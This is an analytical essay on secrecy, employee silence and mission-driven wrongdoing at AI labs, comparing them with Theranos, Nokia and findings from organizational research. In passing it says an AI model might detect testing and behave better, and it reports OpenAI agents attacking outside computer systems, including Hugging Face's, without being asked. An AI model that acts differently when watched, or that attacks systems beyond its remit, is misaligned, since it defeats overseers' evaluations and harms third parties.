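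Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic used compartmentalization, telling people about a particular method for training models more efficiently only if they needed to know. He said that very few people could therefore leak all of the company's secrets, even if many could leak one, and compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Anthropic has also said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress, though it does publish a good deal of safety research.

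Google DeepMind used to publish much more freely. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff said it had become reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad. There is a case for hiding a new training method that a competitor could exploit, but it's harder to defend hiding a result because it is embarrassing, especially if the result concerns safety.

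The most secretive of these labs is probably Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals, and that the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so no customer would find a fault before then. Sutskever said in late 2025 that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually.

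### Why AI labs have better reasons for secrecy

Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have nearly the whole product, whereas someone who stole an iPhone prototype would still need factories to copy it. The thief could remove the model's safeguards and run it on rented computers, and the lab could never get the weights back. A 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, described 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, including bribing employees. Limiting access to the weights is therefore a safety measure, and so is hiding the details of filters that stop people from getting help with bioweapons.

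Access restrictions that keep out spies can also keep out skeptical colleagues. A lab can keep its weights and training methods secret without hiding test results, accidents or disagreements about risk. If it also limits that information to a small group, it is either being careless or protecting itself from criticism.

Apple's defense also works badly for unreleased models. Labs use their models internally before selling them, and a model that helps write the lab's code could do damage there before any customer saw it. Some faults might not be obvious even after release, because an AI model, unlike a phone, might detect that it is being tested and behave better.

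### Letting some outsiders in

A lab can share part of a secret with some of its staff. Borpujari (2021) found that the Manhattan Project had an area of "open secrecy", in which some people were only partly included in the group that knew. Similarly, a lab could let safety researchers on other teams read a model's test results without showing them how to train it. Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge worked because the plant's engineers learned how to handle uranium safely without needing the bomb's design.

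Outside reviewers can do some of the checking that colleagues would otherwise have done. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones about both. Competitors have a strong incentive to look for faults, but the models they tested were already available to the public. That year Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review its report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

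Reviewers need enough time as well as access. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities had turned up only after two months. Reviewers should also be able to publish criticism without the lab's permission and to see models that the lab uses but hasn't released. Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge because he happened to be there and knew what to look for. A reviewer with a few weeks at a lab of several thousand people would depend heavily on employees to point out problems.

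## Why employees stay silent: Theranos and the AI labs

Employees often notice problems that they never report. Organizational researchers call withholding a concern "silence" and raising it with people who could act on it "voice." By this definition, an engineer who complains only to her husband is silent, but one who thinks everything is fine isn't, because she has nothing to withhold. Their manager can't tell them apart, because neither speaks up in the weekly meeting.

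### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organization can either leave it ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Most people leave a bad restaurant but stay and argue with their relatives. Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most useful, tend to leave first.

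A loyal member stays for a while in the hope that things will improve, and has a reason to help improve them. But managers listen to a complaint partly because the person making it might leave, so they can safely ignore someone who never would. Hirschman also thought that people who give up a lot to join a group may be slow to admit that it is getting worse, though they may fight hard for the group once they do.

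A researcher who quits an AI lab because its work may endanger everyone is still in danger, unlike a diner who walks out of a restaurant and no longer has to eat the food. Hirschman saw that this could persuade people to stay and try to make a bad policy slightly better. He was thinking of American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War, and he noticed that this reasoning was convenient for them, because the worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to stay in their jobs.

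### How silence becomes collective

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why employees throughout an organization stay silent. Their model starts with managers, who dislike hearing that they have failed and often believe, without saying so, that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who believe these things keep decisions to themselves, set up few ways for employees to report bad news, and react badly when employees report it anyway.

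Employees then tell each other what happened to people who raised concerns. Someone hears that a colleague questioned a deadline and lost a good assignment, and tells two other people. Before long, people who have never raised a concern are sure that speaking up would be pointless and risky. Managers hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees, which confirms what they already believed.

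*Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern article about this work, cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. The belief that agreement is healthy is the part of the model most relevant to companies with an intense mission, because these companies choose people for their agreement.

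Employees can also censor themselves when their managers have done nothing wrong. James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company and found that many followed rules about speaking that nobody had taught them there. In a 2011 paper, they tested five of these rules with further surveys:

- The boss helped design the current way of doing things, so criticism of it will sound like criticism of the boss.
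- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

People bring these rules with them from earlier jobs, and probably from school and family, so an open-minded new manager may inherit a silent team. The rule about data seems especially harmful at an AI lab. Something like it kept Vendrov silent at Anthropic, and solid data on many of the dangers that worry AI researchers would arrive too late.

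### Studies of speaking up

Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without being punished. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company through surveys, interviews and observation. Members of safer teams were more likely to discuss mistakes and ask for help, which appeared to explain why their teams performed better. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion. Members of a close team may avoid disagreeing because they are fond of each other.

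Later research mostly agrees. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and co-authors combined 136 samples, with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, and found that psychological safety was associated with more learning and information sharing. But most of the underlying studies surveyed people only once, so they can't establish cause. A team that is doing well, for example, may feel safe because it has few failures to discuss.

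Employees stay silent in ordinary offices too, not just in corporate cults. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people from part-time MBA classes who worked in fields such as consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and the most common reason was fear of being labeled negatively and damaging relationships. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Interviews with 40 MBA students can't show how common silence is in general.

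Employees seem to stay silent partly because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment and surveys of healthcare workers and of employees across many industries. In all three, a sense of powerlessness played a key role in people's silence.

Nokia shows the harm this can do. In the mid-2000s the Finnish company sold more phones than anyone else, but by 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016) interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers and engineers, to find out why Nokia had responded so badly to the iPhone. They found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed their staff for quick results. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom shouted and pounded tables, so they gave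 optimistic reports about Nokia's aging Symbian software and promised features they couldn't deliver on time. The top managers believed the reports and kept pressing for more.

The people Vuori and Huy interviewed already knew that Nokia had lost, and it is more comfortable to remember being afraid to report a problem than failing to see it. Apple and Google might also have won even if everyone at Nokia had been candid. But nobody at Nokia seems to have kept quiet out of devotion to a cause, so deadlines and bad-tempered bosses can be enough to silence a company's managers.

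None of these studies isolates the intensity of a company's mission as a cause of silence. Researchers would need to compare similar workplaces that differed mainly in how fervently people believed in the mission, or change the mission and observe the effect. Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam came somewhat closer in a 2008 study of 606 nurses in 30 work groups. Nurses who were committed to their profession and identified with their group were less likely to stay silent, especially where the group thought decisions were made fairly. So commitment can encourage people to speak if they expect a fair hearing. But nursing has its own professional standards, and a nurse's commitment to patients is different from a belief that one particular hospital must win.

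### What laboratory staff saw at Theranos

Theranos is the usual example of how a mission can silence employees. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, at 19, to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. She ran it with its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was secretly her boyfriend. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2018 complaint, Theranos raised more than $700 million while misleading investors about its technology and business. Its own analyzer could perform only a small number of tests, and the company ran most of its patients' tests on machines made by other companies.

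Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, soon after leaving college. Both admired Holmes, and Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state, sat on the board. In the laboratory they found that the company's device, the Edison, often failed quality checks, in which staff test a sample whose correct result they already know. Cheung later testified that colleagues discarded outlying results to get the machine to pass. The reporter John Carreyrou, who exposed the company in the *Wall Street Journal* and wrote the book *Bad Blood*, describes a syphilis test that correctly identified only 65% of positive samples in one trial and 80% in another, although the company's report put the figure at 95%.

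Tyler Shultz took his concerns to Holmes in person, then in a long email in early 2014. Balwani answered with a contemptuous message about Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, and said anyone else would have received a harsher reply. Shultz resigned. When Cheung complained, Balwani asked what qualified her to question the results and told her to get on with her job. She left too. Together they went to George Shultz, who didn't believe them because Holmes and others had assured him the machines worked.

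Most of their colleagues knew less. Carreyrou reports that Holmes kept engineers and chemists from talking to one another about the device they were building together, so that information passed through her. The clinical laboratory had one room for commercial machines and another for Edisons, and managers kept a state inspector out of the Edison room in 2013. Balwani monitored staff email and checked how many hours people worked.

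The pressure got worse after Cheung and Shultz left. In 2015 Theranos suspected Shultz of talking to Carreyrou. Two of its lawyers were waiting upstairs when he visited his grandfather's house, and came down with legal papers. He refused to sign a statement naming other sources, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. A stranger handed Cheung a letter threatening a lawsuit. The envelope was addressed to a temporary address that almost nobody knew she was using, which convinced her that somebody was following her.

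That September she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its inspectors had found problems that posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Theranos later voided two years of Edison results. In 2022 one jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges about patients. Another convicted Balwani on all 12 counts. Holmes received a sentence of more than 11 years and Balwani nearly 13. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

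### Belief, fear and deception at Theranos

Theranos's leaders often talked about its mission. Holmes spoke of a world where nobody would have to say goodbye too soon to someone they loved. Carreyrou reports that she told employees she was building a religion and that those who didn't believe should leave. He also reports that Balwani repeated the point with an obscenity. After Carreyrou's first article appeared, staff at a company meeting chanted an insult that included his name.

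Belief in the company's mission led Cheung and Shultz to speak up rather than stay quiet. They thought that accurate tests could save lives, and Shultz wrote to Holmes assuming she would want to know. They were more like zookeepers outraged at their zoo than like members of a cult. The two people running the company were the ones most clearly unwilling to hear awkward facts.

Deception explains much of everyone else's silence. An engineer who never saw a patient's result had nothing to report, and neither did an office worker who had heard that the device was being used in military helicopters. Fear explains more of the silence among people who did know, including former employees who wouldn't talk to Carreyrou on the record because of their confidentiality agreements. The mission probably did the most damage through its effect on the people who heard employees' warnings. George Shultz was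 wise and experienced and had known his grandson all his life, but he believed in Holmes's vision and trusted her over him.

Warnings also reached the top of Theranos. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had warned Holmes before leaving in 2014. More psychological safety would have brought the bad news to Holmes and Balwani sooner, but they already had it. When the people in charge are hiding the fault themselves, an employee needs someone outside the company to tell and must be able to bear the consequences of telling them.

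### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI stood to lose a great deal by criticizing it. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, declined to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

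Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents containing the provision, some of which bore his signature, though executives do sign things they haven't read. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

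An agreement like this can silence people even if the company never enforces it, because an employee with millions of dollars at stake won't want to find out whether it would. Outsiders may then mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said that the people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Meta went further and enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir about the company.

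Former OpenAI staff have also described subtler pressures. American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a parting message in 2025 that the company had grown more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on the safety of future systems, said when he resigned in May 2024 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Leike had used voice first, then turned to exit when it failed, and went to Anthropic.

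Safety-minded researchers often leave one lab for another, which deprives the first lab of internal critics and helps the second move faster. This is unusual by Hirschman's standards, because customers who leave a bad company for a better one put pressure on the bad company to improve. Anthropic was itself founded by people who left OpenAI, and it gave OpenAI another rival to race against.

### The right to warn and the laws that followed

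In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other methods have failed.

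The letter's most contestable request is that employees be allowed to go public. A lab has real secrets, and an employee who is sincerely mistaken could reveal something dangerous. The letter accepted that trade secrets should be protected, and supported going public only when there was no adequate channel for raising concerns. But employees would have to judge whether a channel was adequate, and companies would often disagree with them.

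California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of what the letter asked for. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

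The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains new models may fall outside it. It also doesn't protect someone who posts concerns on X. New York's later RAISE Act borrows much from California's law but has no comparable section for employees. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, though an employee would again need to point to a breach.

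Companies' whistleblowing policies vary, and outsiders have trouble comparing them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A written policy also does little to encourage employees to speak up if they have watched colleagues lose their jobs for criticism, as they did at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

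### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He believed both were racing to build AI that improves itself and gambling with everyone's lives.

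Coxon said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Anthropic staff, he said, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's mission has given its employees a reason to carry on despite a danger they understand.

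He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, this silence would be unusual because the bosses themselves would be hiding bad news from the public. At Nokia, middle managers hid it from their bosses.

Coxon's evidence is limited, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what competitive pressure would do next, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure but never called it fake. He also said that private companies shouldn't be making such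 a decision alone.

Leaving cost him money, because Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed six months, and he left two months short of that. He was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, although he still held equity in OpenAI and could be suspected of wanting to hurt its rival.

The reaction inside Anthropic was more surprising than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account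 "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, wrote that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are. In the same thread, reproduced in the newsletter The Code, he wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". He said he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Hirschman found the same reasoning in Vietnam-era officials. It may still be sound, since somebody has to do the research and Marks may well be better at it than whoever would replace him.

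These replies are strong evidence that Anthropic's staff can say frightening things about AI in public, but weaker evidence that they can say anything they like. The belief that AI could kill everyone is close to official doctrine at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei has given similar odds. Hubinger needed more courage to admit that the company has no plan, since it was about to sell shares to the public. Stronger evidence would be a current employee saying that Anthropic shouldn't build its next model, or that its leaders couldn't be trusted to decide. Coxon said something close to that, but only as he was leaving.

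The replies are also poor evidence that the danger is as great as Coxon says. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at a company that looks for people who take the risk seriously, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks talk of human extinction by 2030 is fantasy, but credits Coxon with showing what people at the two labs believe.

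### Amodei's response

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that agreed with much of it and said AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

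The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", the blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Paddo thinks they agreed only on what the problem was. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei's plan let Anthropic keep training models and, for the time being, set its own pace. Karpf (2026) objects on similar grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Amodei was offering to regulate a race he was winning.

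By November, Amodei had gone a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he reports that the outside evaluators have started work and proposes laws, including speed limits on self-improving AI. He also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

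It is hard to say how much of this was due to employees. In July, more than 1,000 people at frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Amodei took the phrase for his essay from that letter and linked to it. But some of Anthropic's co-founders had signed it too, so the letter may have been the leadership stating its own views as much as employees putting pressure on it. The Hugging Face attack could also have changed Amodei's mind without any letters or resignations.

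### Dissent that is welcome but changes little

Hirschman counts an attempt to change an organization as voice whether or not it succeeds. That seems right, since an employee can make a good case and still lose, and a company that gave in to every objection would struggle to finish its work. Amodei may have heard Coxon's argument many times, considered it honestly, and concluded that a pause would let somebody worse take the lead.

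But Hirschman also described how an organization can welcome dissent and make it harmless. His example, taken from an insider's account of Lyndon Johnson's administration, was George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. Ball's colleagues treated him as the official devil's advocate. At each stage they listened to him politely, felt that they had considered the other side, and escalated. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, and his colleagues could discount his arguments in advance because they knew what he would say.

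A lab could easily do this to its safety researchers. Everyone at Anthropic expects Hubinger to be worried, and his worry may reassure people that someone responsible is working on the problem. It would be unfair to say this has happened, since he and his colleagues also do research that can change how Anthropic trains its models. The company also gave something up with the six-week delay, in a year when six weeks was a long time.

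The best evidence would be decisions that changed because somebody objected, especially expensive ones that the chief executive had wanted to make. Hardly any of these are public. A lab could help by writing down in advance what would make it stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but an employee who thinks that point has already come needs to know what evidence would persuade him. Otherwise the employee can keep arguing, but may eventually decide that it won't make any difference and give up, as some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had done.

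## Strong identification with a company and wrongdoing on its behalf

Employees who care deeply about a company may go further than keeping quiet about its faults and lie for it. Researchers who study this usually start with organizational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their membership of an organization. They measure it by asking employees, for example, whether they see the company's successes as their own and whether they take criticism of it personally (both examples are from *The Two-Sided Effect of Leader Unethical Pro-organizational Behaviors on Subordinates' Behaviors*).

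Commitment differs slightly from identification. A committed engineer is fond of her company and wants to stay, but still thinks of it as separate from herself. If a newspaper criticizes the company, she may be sorry, whereas an engineer who identifies with it feels criticized herself. An employee can also be loyal, in Hirschman's sense, out of gratitude or habit alone. In 1998 Janet Dukerich, Roderick Kramer and Judi McLean Parks wrote about a "dark side" of identification that included overidentification, in which a person's sense of self depends so heavily on the organization that they lose the distance needed to judge it.

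Most identification with a company doesn't lead to wrongdoing, and companies have good reasons to want it. Employees who identify with their organization tend to be more satisfied, do their jobs better, help others more and stay longer, according to research that Payne (2023) reviews in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* combined 40 studies and found that these employees also tend to speak up more. So the employees most attached to a company may also be the most likely to warn it about a mistake.

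### What counts as wrongdoing for the company

Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham coined the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for wrongdoing that an employee commits to benefit the employer. Under the definition in their 2011 article, *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, the employee must intend to help the organization or its members, and the act must violate the law or widely accepted standards of conduct. Breaking a company rule is not enough. The Macintosh engineers who hid a Sony employee in a closet disobeyed Steve Jobs for Apple's sake, but few people outside Apple would think they had done anything very wrong.

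In a clearer case, described in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, Kobe Steel employees, including managers, forged data about the company's materials for its economic benefit. Keeping quiet can also be wrongdoing on a company's behalf, as when a salesperson doesn't mention a dangerous fault because the customer might not buy.

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened phony accounts in customers' names, and Payne includes this among cases where employees thought they were benefiting their employer. But the staff could lose their jobs if they missed sales targets, so many were probably protecting themselves. The laboratory workers at Theranos who discarded unfavorable results may have been doing the same.

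### Identification and repaying favors

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies of whether employees who identify strongly with their organization are more willing to do wrong for it. The researchers expected that they would be, and that the link would be stronger among people with "positive reciprocity beliefs", who think they should do something in return for a company that treats them well.

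According to BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the researchers were surprised that their first prediction failed. Identification with a company did not predict wrongdoing by itself, but it did when people also believed strongly in repaying favors.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose employees rate their willingness to mislead a customer for the company's benefit on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average answers are these:

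| | Weak belief in repaying favors | Strong belief in repaying favors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak identification | 2 | 2 |
| Strong identification | 2 | 3 |

Identification has no effect among people with a weak belief in repaying favors, but adds one point among people with a strong belief. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction, which here is 1 − 0 = 1. If the four groups were the same size, a researcher who never asked about favors would find an average of 2 for weak identifiers and 2.5 for strong ones. The researcher would then report a half-point effect for everybody, when the effect was one point for half the employees and zero for the rest.

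Umphress and colleagues suggest that these employees may expect the company to reward them later. Another possible motive is gratitude, and a grateful employee might lie even if nobody would ever find out. BYU reports that Bingham advises managers to keep encouraging identification but to reward only ethical behavior. That should work better on employees who expect a reward than on grateful ones, because a reward depends on a boss noticing the lie and approving of it.

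Identifying with a profession may also weaken the urge to repay an employer. In *Combined Effects of Organizational and Professional Identification on the Reciprocity Dynamic*, Hekman, Bigley and colleagues studied physicians employed by an organization. The link between feeling supported by the employer and performing well was strongest among physicians who identified strongly with the organization and weakly with their profession. The study measured performance, so it can't show that professional identification prevents wrongdoing, but the result is consistent with the way the zookeepers judged their zoo by how it treated the animals.

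AI researchers have no equivalent of a medical license, although many safety researchers belong to a community that is older and broader than any one lab. AI labs have also made many of their researchers rich, and a researcher who believes in repaying favors could feel that they owe the company a great deal.

### How people excuse themselves

Most people who lie for an employer don't think of themselves as liars. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people set aside their moral standards so they can break them without guilt. He listed eight, and Payne illustrates them with an employee who misleads a customer about a product's safety.

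An AI researcher who leaves a worrying test result out of a public safety report could use all eight. She might tell herself that the company's survival matters more than one result, that she is only simplifying the report, and that competitors publish even less. She might also think that her boss probably wanted the result left out, that several colleagues read the draft and could have objected, and that the result may have been a fluke. Finally, she might decide that outsiders are too ignorant to understand the result, and blame them for not asking about it.

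Some of these excuses might be true. Competitors may well publish less, but that doesn't affect whether the report misleads its readers.

In 2016 Chen, Chen and Sheldon reported three studies conducted in China and the United States. People who identified more strongly with their organization were more willing to do wrong for it, and moral disengagement appeared to explain why. The link was stronger when employees thought competition in their industry was fierce, perhaps because an excuse is more convincing when the company's survival seems to be at risk. The third study was an experiment, which gives better evidence about cause than a survey does, but it used invented scenarios and so can't show what people would do at work.

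The finding about competition is uncomfortable for AI labs, which compete fiercely. In *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, a Chinese-language profile of Dario Amodei, 赵 cites a person in frequent contact with Anthropic's founders as recalling that a fear that Sam Altman would bring about the end of the world held them together early on. An employee who shares that fear would see losing to OpenAI as much worse than losing a sale, and might accept almost any excuse for doing wrong to win.

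### How strong the link is

Taken together, studies show a weak link between identifying with an organization and wrongdoing on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.188, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Identification would therefore account for about 3.5% of the differences between people in such wrongdoing.

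Results vary between individual studies. Payne surveyed professional workers and found that moral disengagement was associated with wrongdoing on a company's behalf, but the results cast doubt on whether identification predicts it. The opposite effect is also plausible. *Feeling Identified vs. Behaving as Such* proposed that people who identify with an employer might behave more ethically to maintain their group's good image. This could be important at a company that is proud of being honest.

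Much wrongdoing "for the company" may instead be for the employee's own benefit. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) combined earlier research to compare the two explanations. Ignoring their signs, correlations with such wrongdoing averaged only 0.09 for traits and attitudes that suggest a wish to help the employer, and 0.33 for those that suggest self-interest. These averages cover many traits, so they can't settle how much identification matters, but they make it seem less likely that the typical wrongdoer is a devoted employee acting against their conscience for the company's sake.

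*Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who do wrong for their employers tend to put more voluntary effort into the organization, though they also tend to have more negative attitudes to work. So a manager could easily miss the problem in someone who is always helping out.

Most of this research relies on self-reports. The questionnaire that Umphress and colleagues developed also mainly covers hypothetical acts, such as whether an employee would exaggerate a product's quality if it helped the company. People may say they would do something and never do it, and those who have committed fraud have an obvious reason to deny that they would. One item is about concealing damaging information from the public, and an Apple engineer might agree with it while thinking only of something minor, such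 as not disclosing that a phone is delayed.

Because the data are mostly correlations, wrongdoing on a company's behalf could also lead people to identify with it more strongly. A person who has lied for a company may explain the lie to themselves by deciding that the company means a great deal to them.

### Whether a mission can justify harm

A company with an intense mission gives its employees an excuse that a paper mill can't offer. The argument goes like this:

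1. The mission matters more than anything else.
2. The company's success serves the mission.
3. Therefore, harm that helps the company succeed is justified.

For most companies the first premise is false. Nothing terrible would have happened, for example, if WeWork had failed in its stated mission to "elevate the world's consciousness". The premise is much more plausible at an AI lab whose employees think the technology could kill everyone. But even when one goal matters more than any other, the people pursuing it still have other duties. Saving lives is a hospital's most important purpose, but it would still be wrong for its surgeons to take a kidney from an unwilling visitor to save a patient.

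The second premise is a claim about facts, and strong identification makes it especially hard to examine. If an employee defines herself by the company, its victories will feel like progress for the mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter recognized that the company's success and the mission's could conflict. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. An employee at any lab could ask herself how she would feel about doing that. If she would mainly feel beaten, she cares about the company partly for its own sake.

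Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The harm might outweigh the benefit, or an honest method might work just as well. People are also bad at predicting which dishonest acts will help. Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests so it could sell more diesel cars, and by May 2020 this had cost it more than $33 billion, according to Payne. A lab that asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology has even more to lose from lying.

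The best-known recent example of where such reasoning can lead is Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money to give it away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good overall, and that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into this. He also had a great deal to gain personally, so self-interest could explain the fraud equally well.

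### "Capes" and responsible power at Anthropic

A former Anthropic employee described a version of this reasoning to the Washington Post, saying that acting responsibly made it "responsible to acquire more power". In the passage that Slashdot quotes, the same person summed up the company's attitude as "we're going to put on our capes".

This is one anonymous person's summary, and the mention of capes suggests that the person found the attitude a little absurd. If the summary is accurate, the reasoning is circular unless somebody outside the company can check whether the company is responsible, which becomes harder as the company gains power.

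The more serious underlying argument is that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier. If other companies will build powerful AI anyway, it is better that some of the leading companies are worried about it. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, since some dangers may not appear in weaker ones. Governments and competitors also pay more attention to a leading company. When Amodei called for AI companies to slow down in September, his essay got far more attention than it would have if he ran the tenth-best lab.

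Critics attack the second premise. D'Ancona (2026) argues in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the company's huge stock market listing and the technology's breakneck pace bring the catastrophe it warns about closer. Competitors do have to work faster to keep up with a strong rival. But nobody knows how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so nobody can know whether it has made AI safer overall.

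The frontier argument might be right, but it has no obvious stopping point, because it can justify the next funding round and the next model as well as the last ones. It also justifies much less than an employee might think. A lab can stay at the frontier by building better models, so the argument doesn't justify deceiving customers or regulators.

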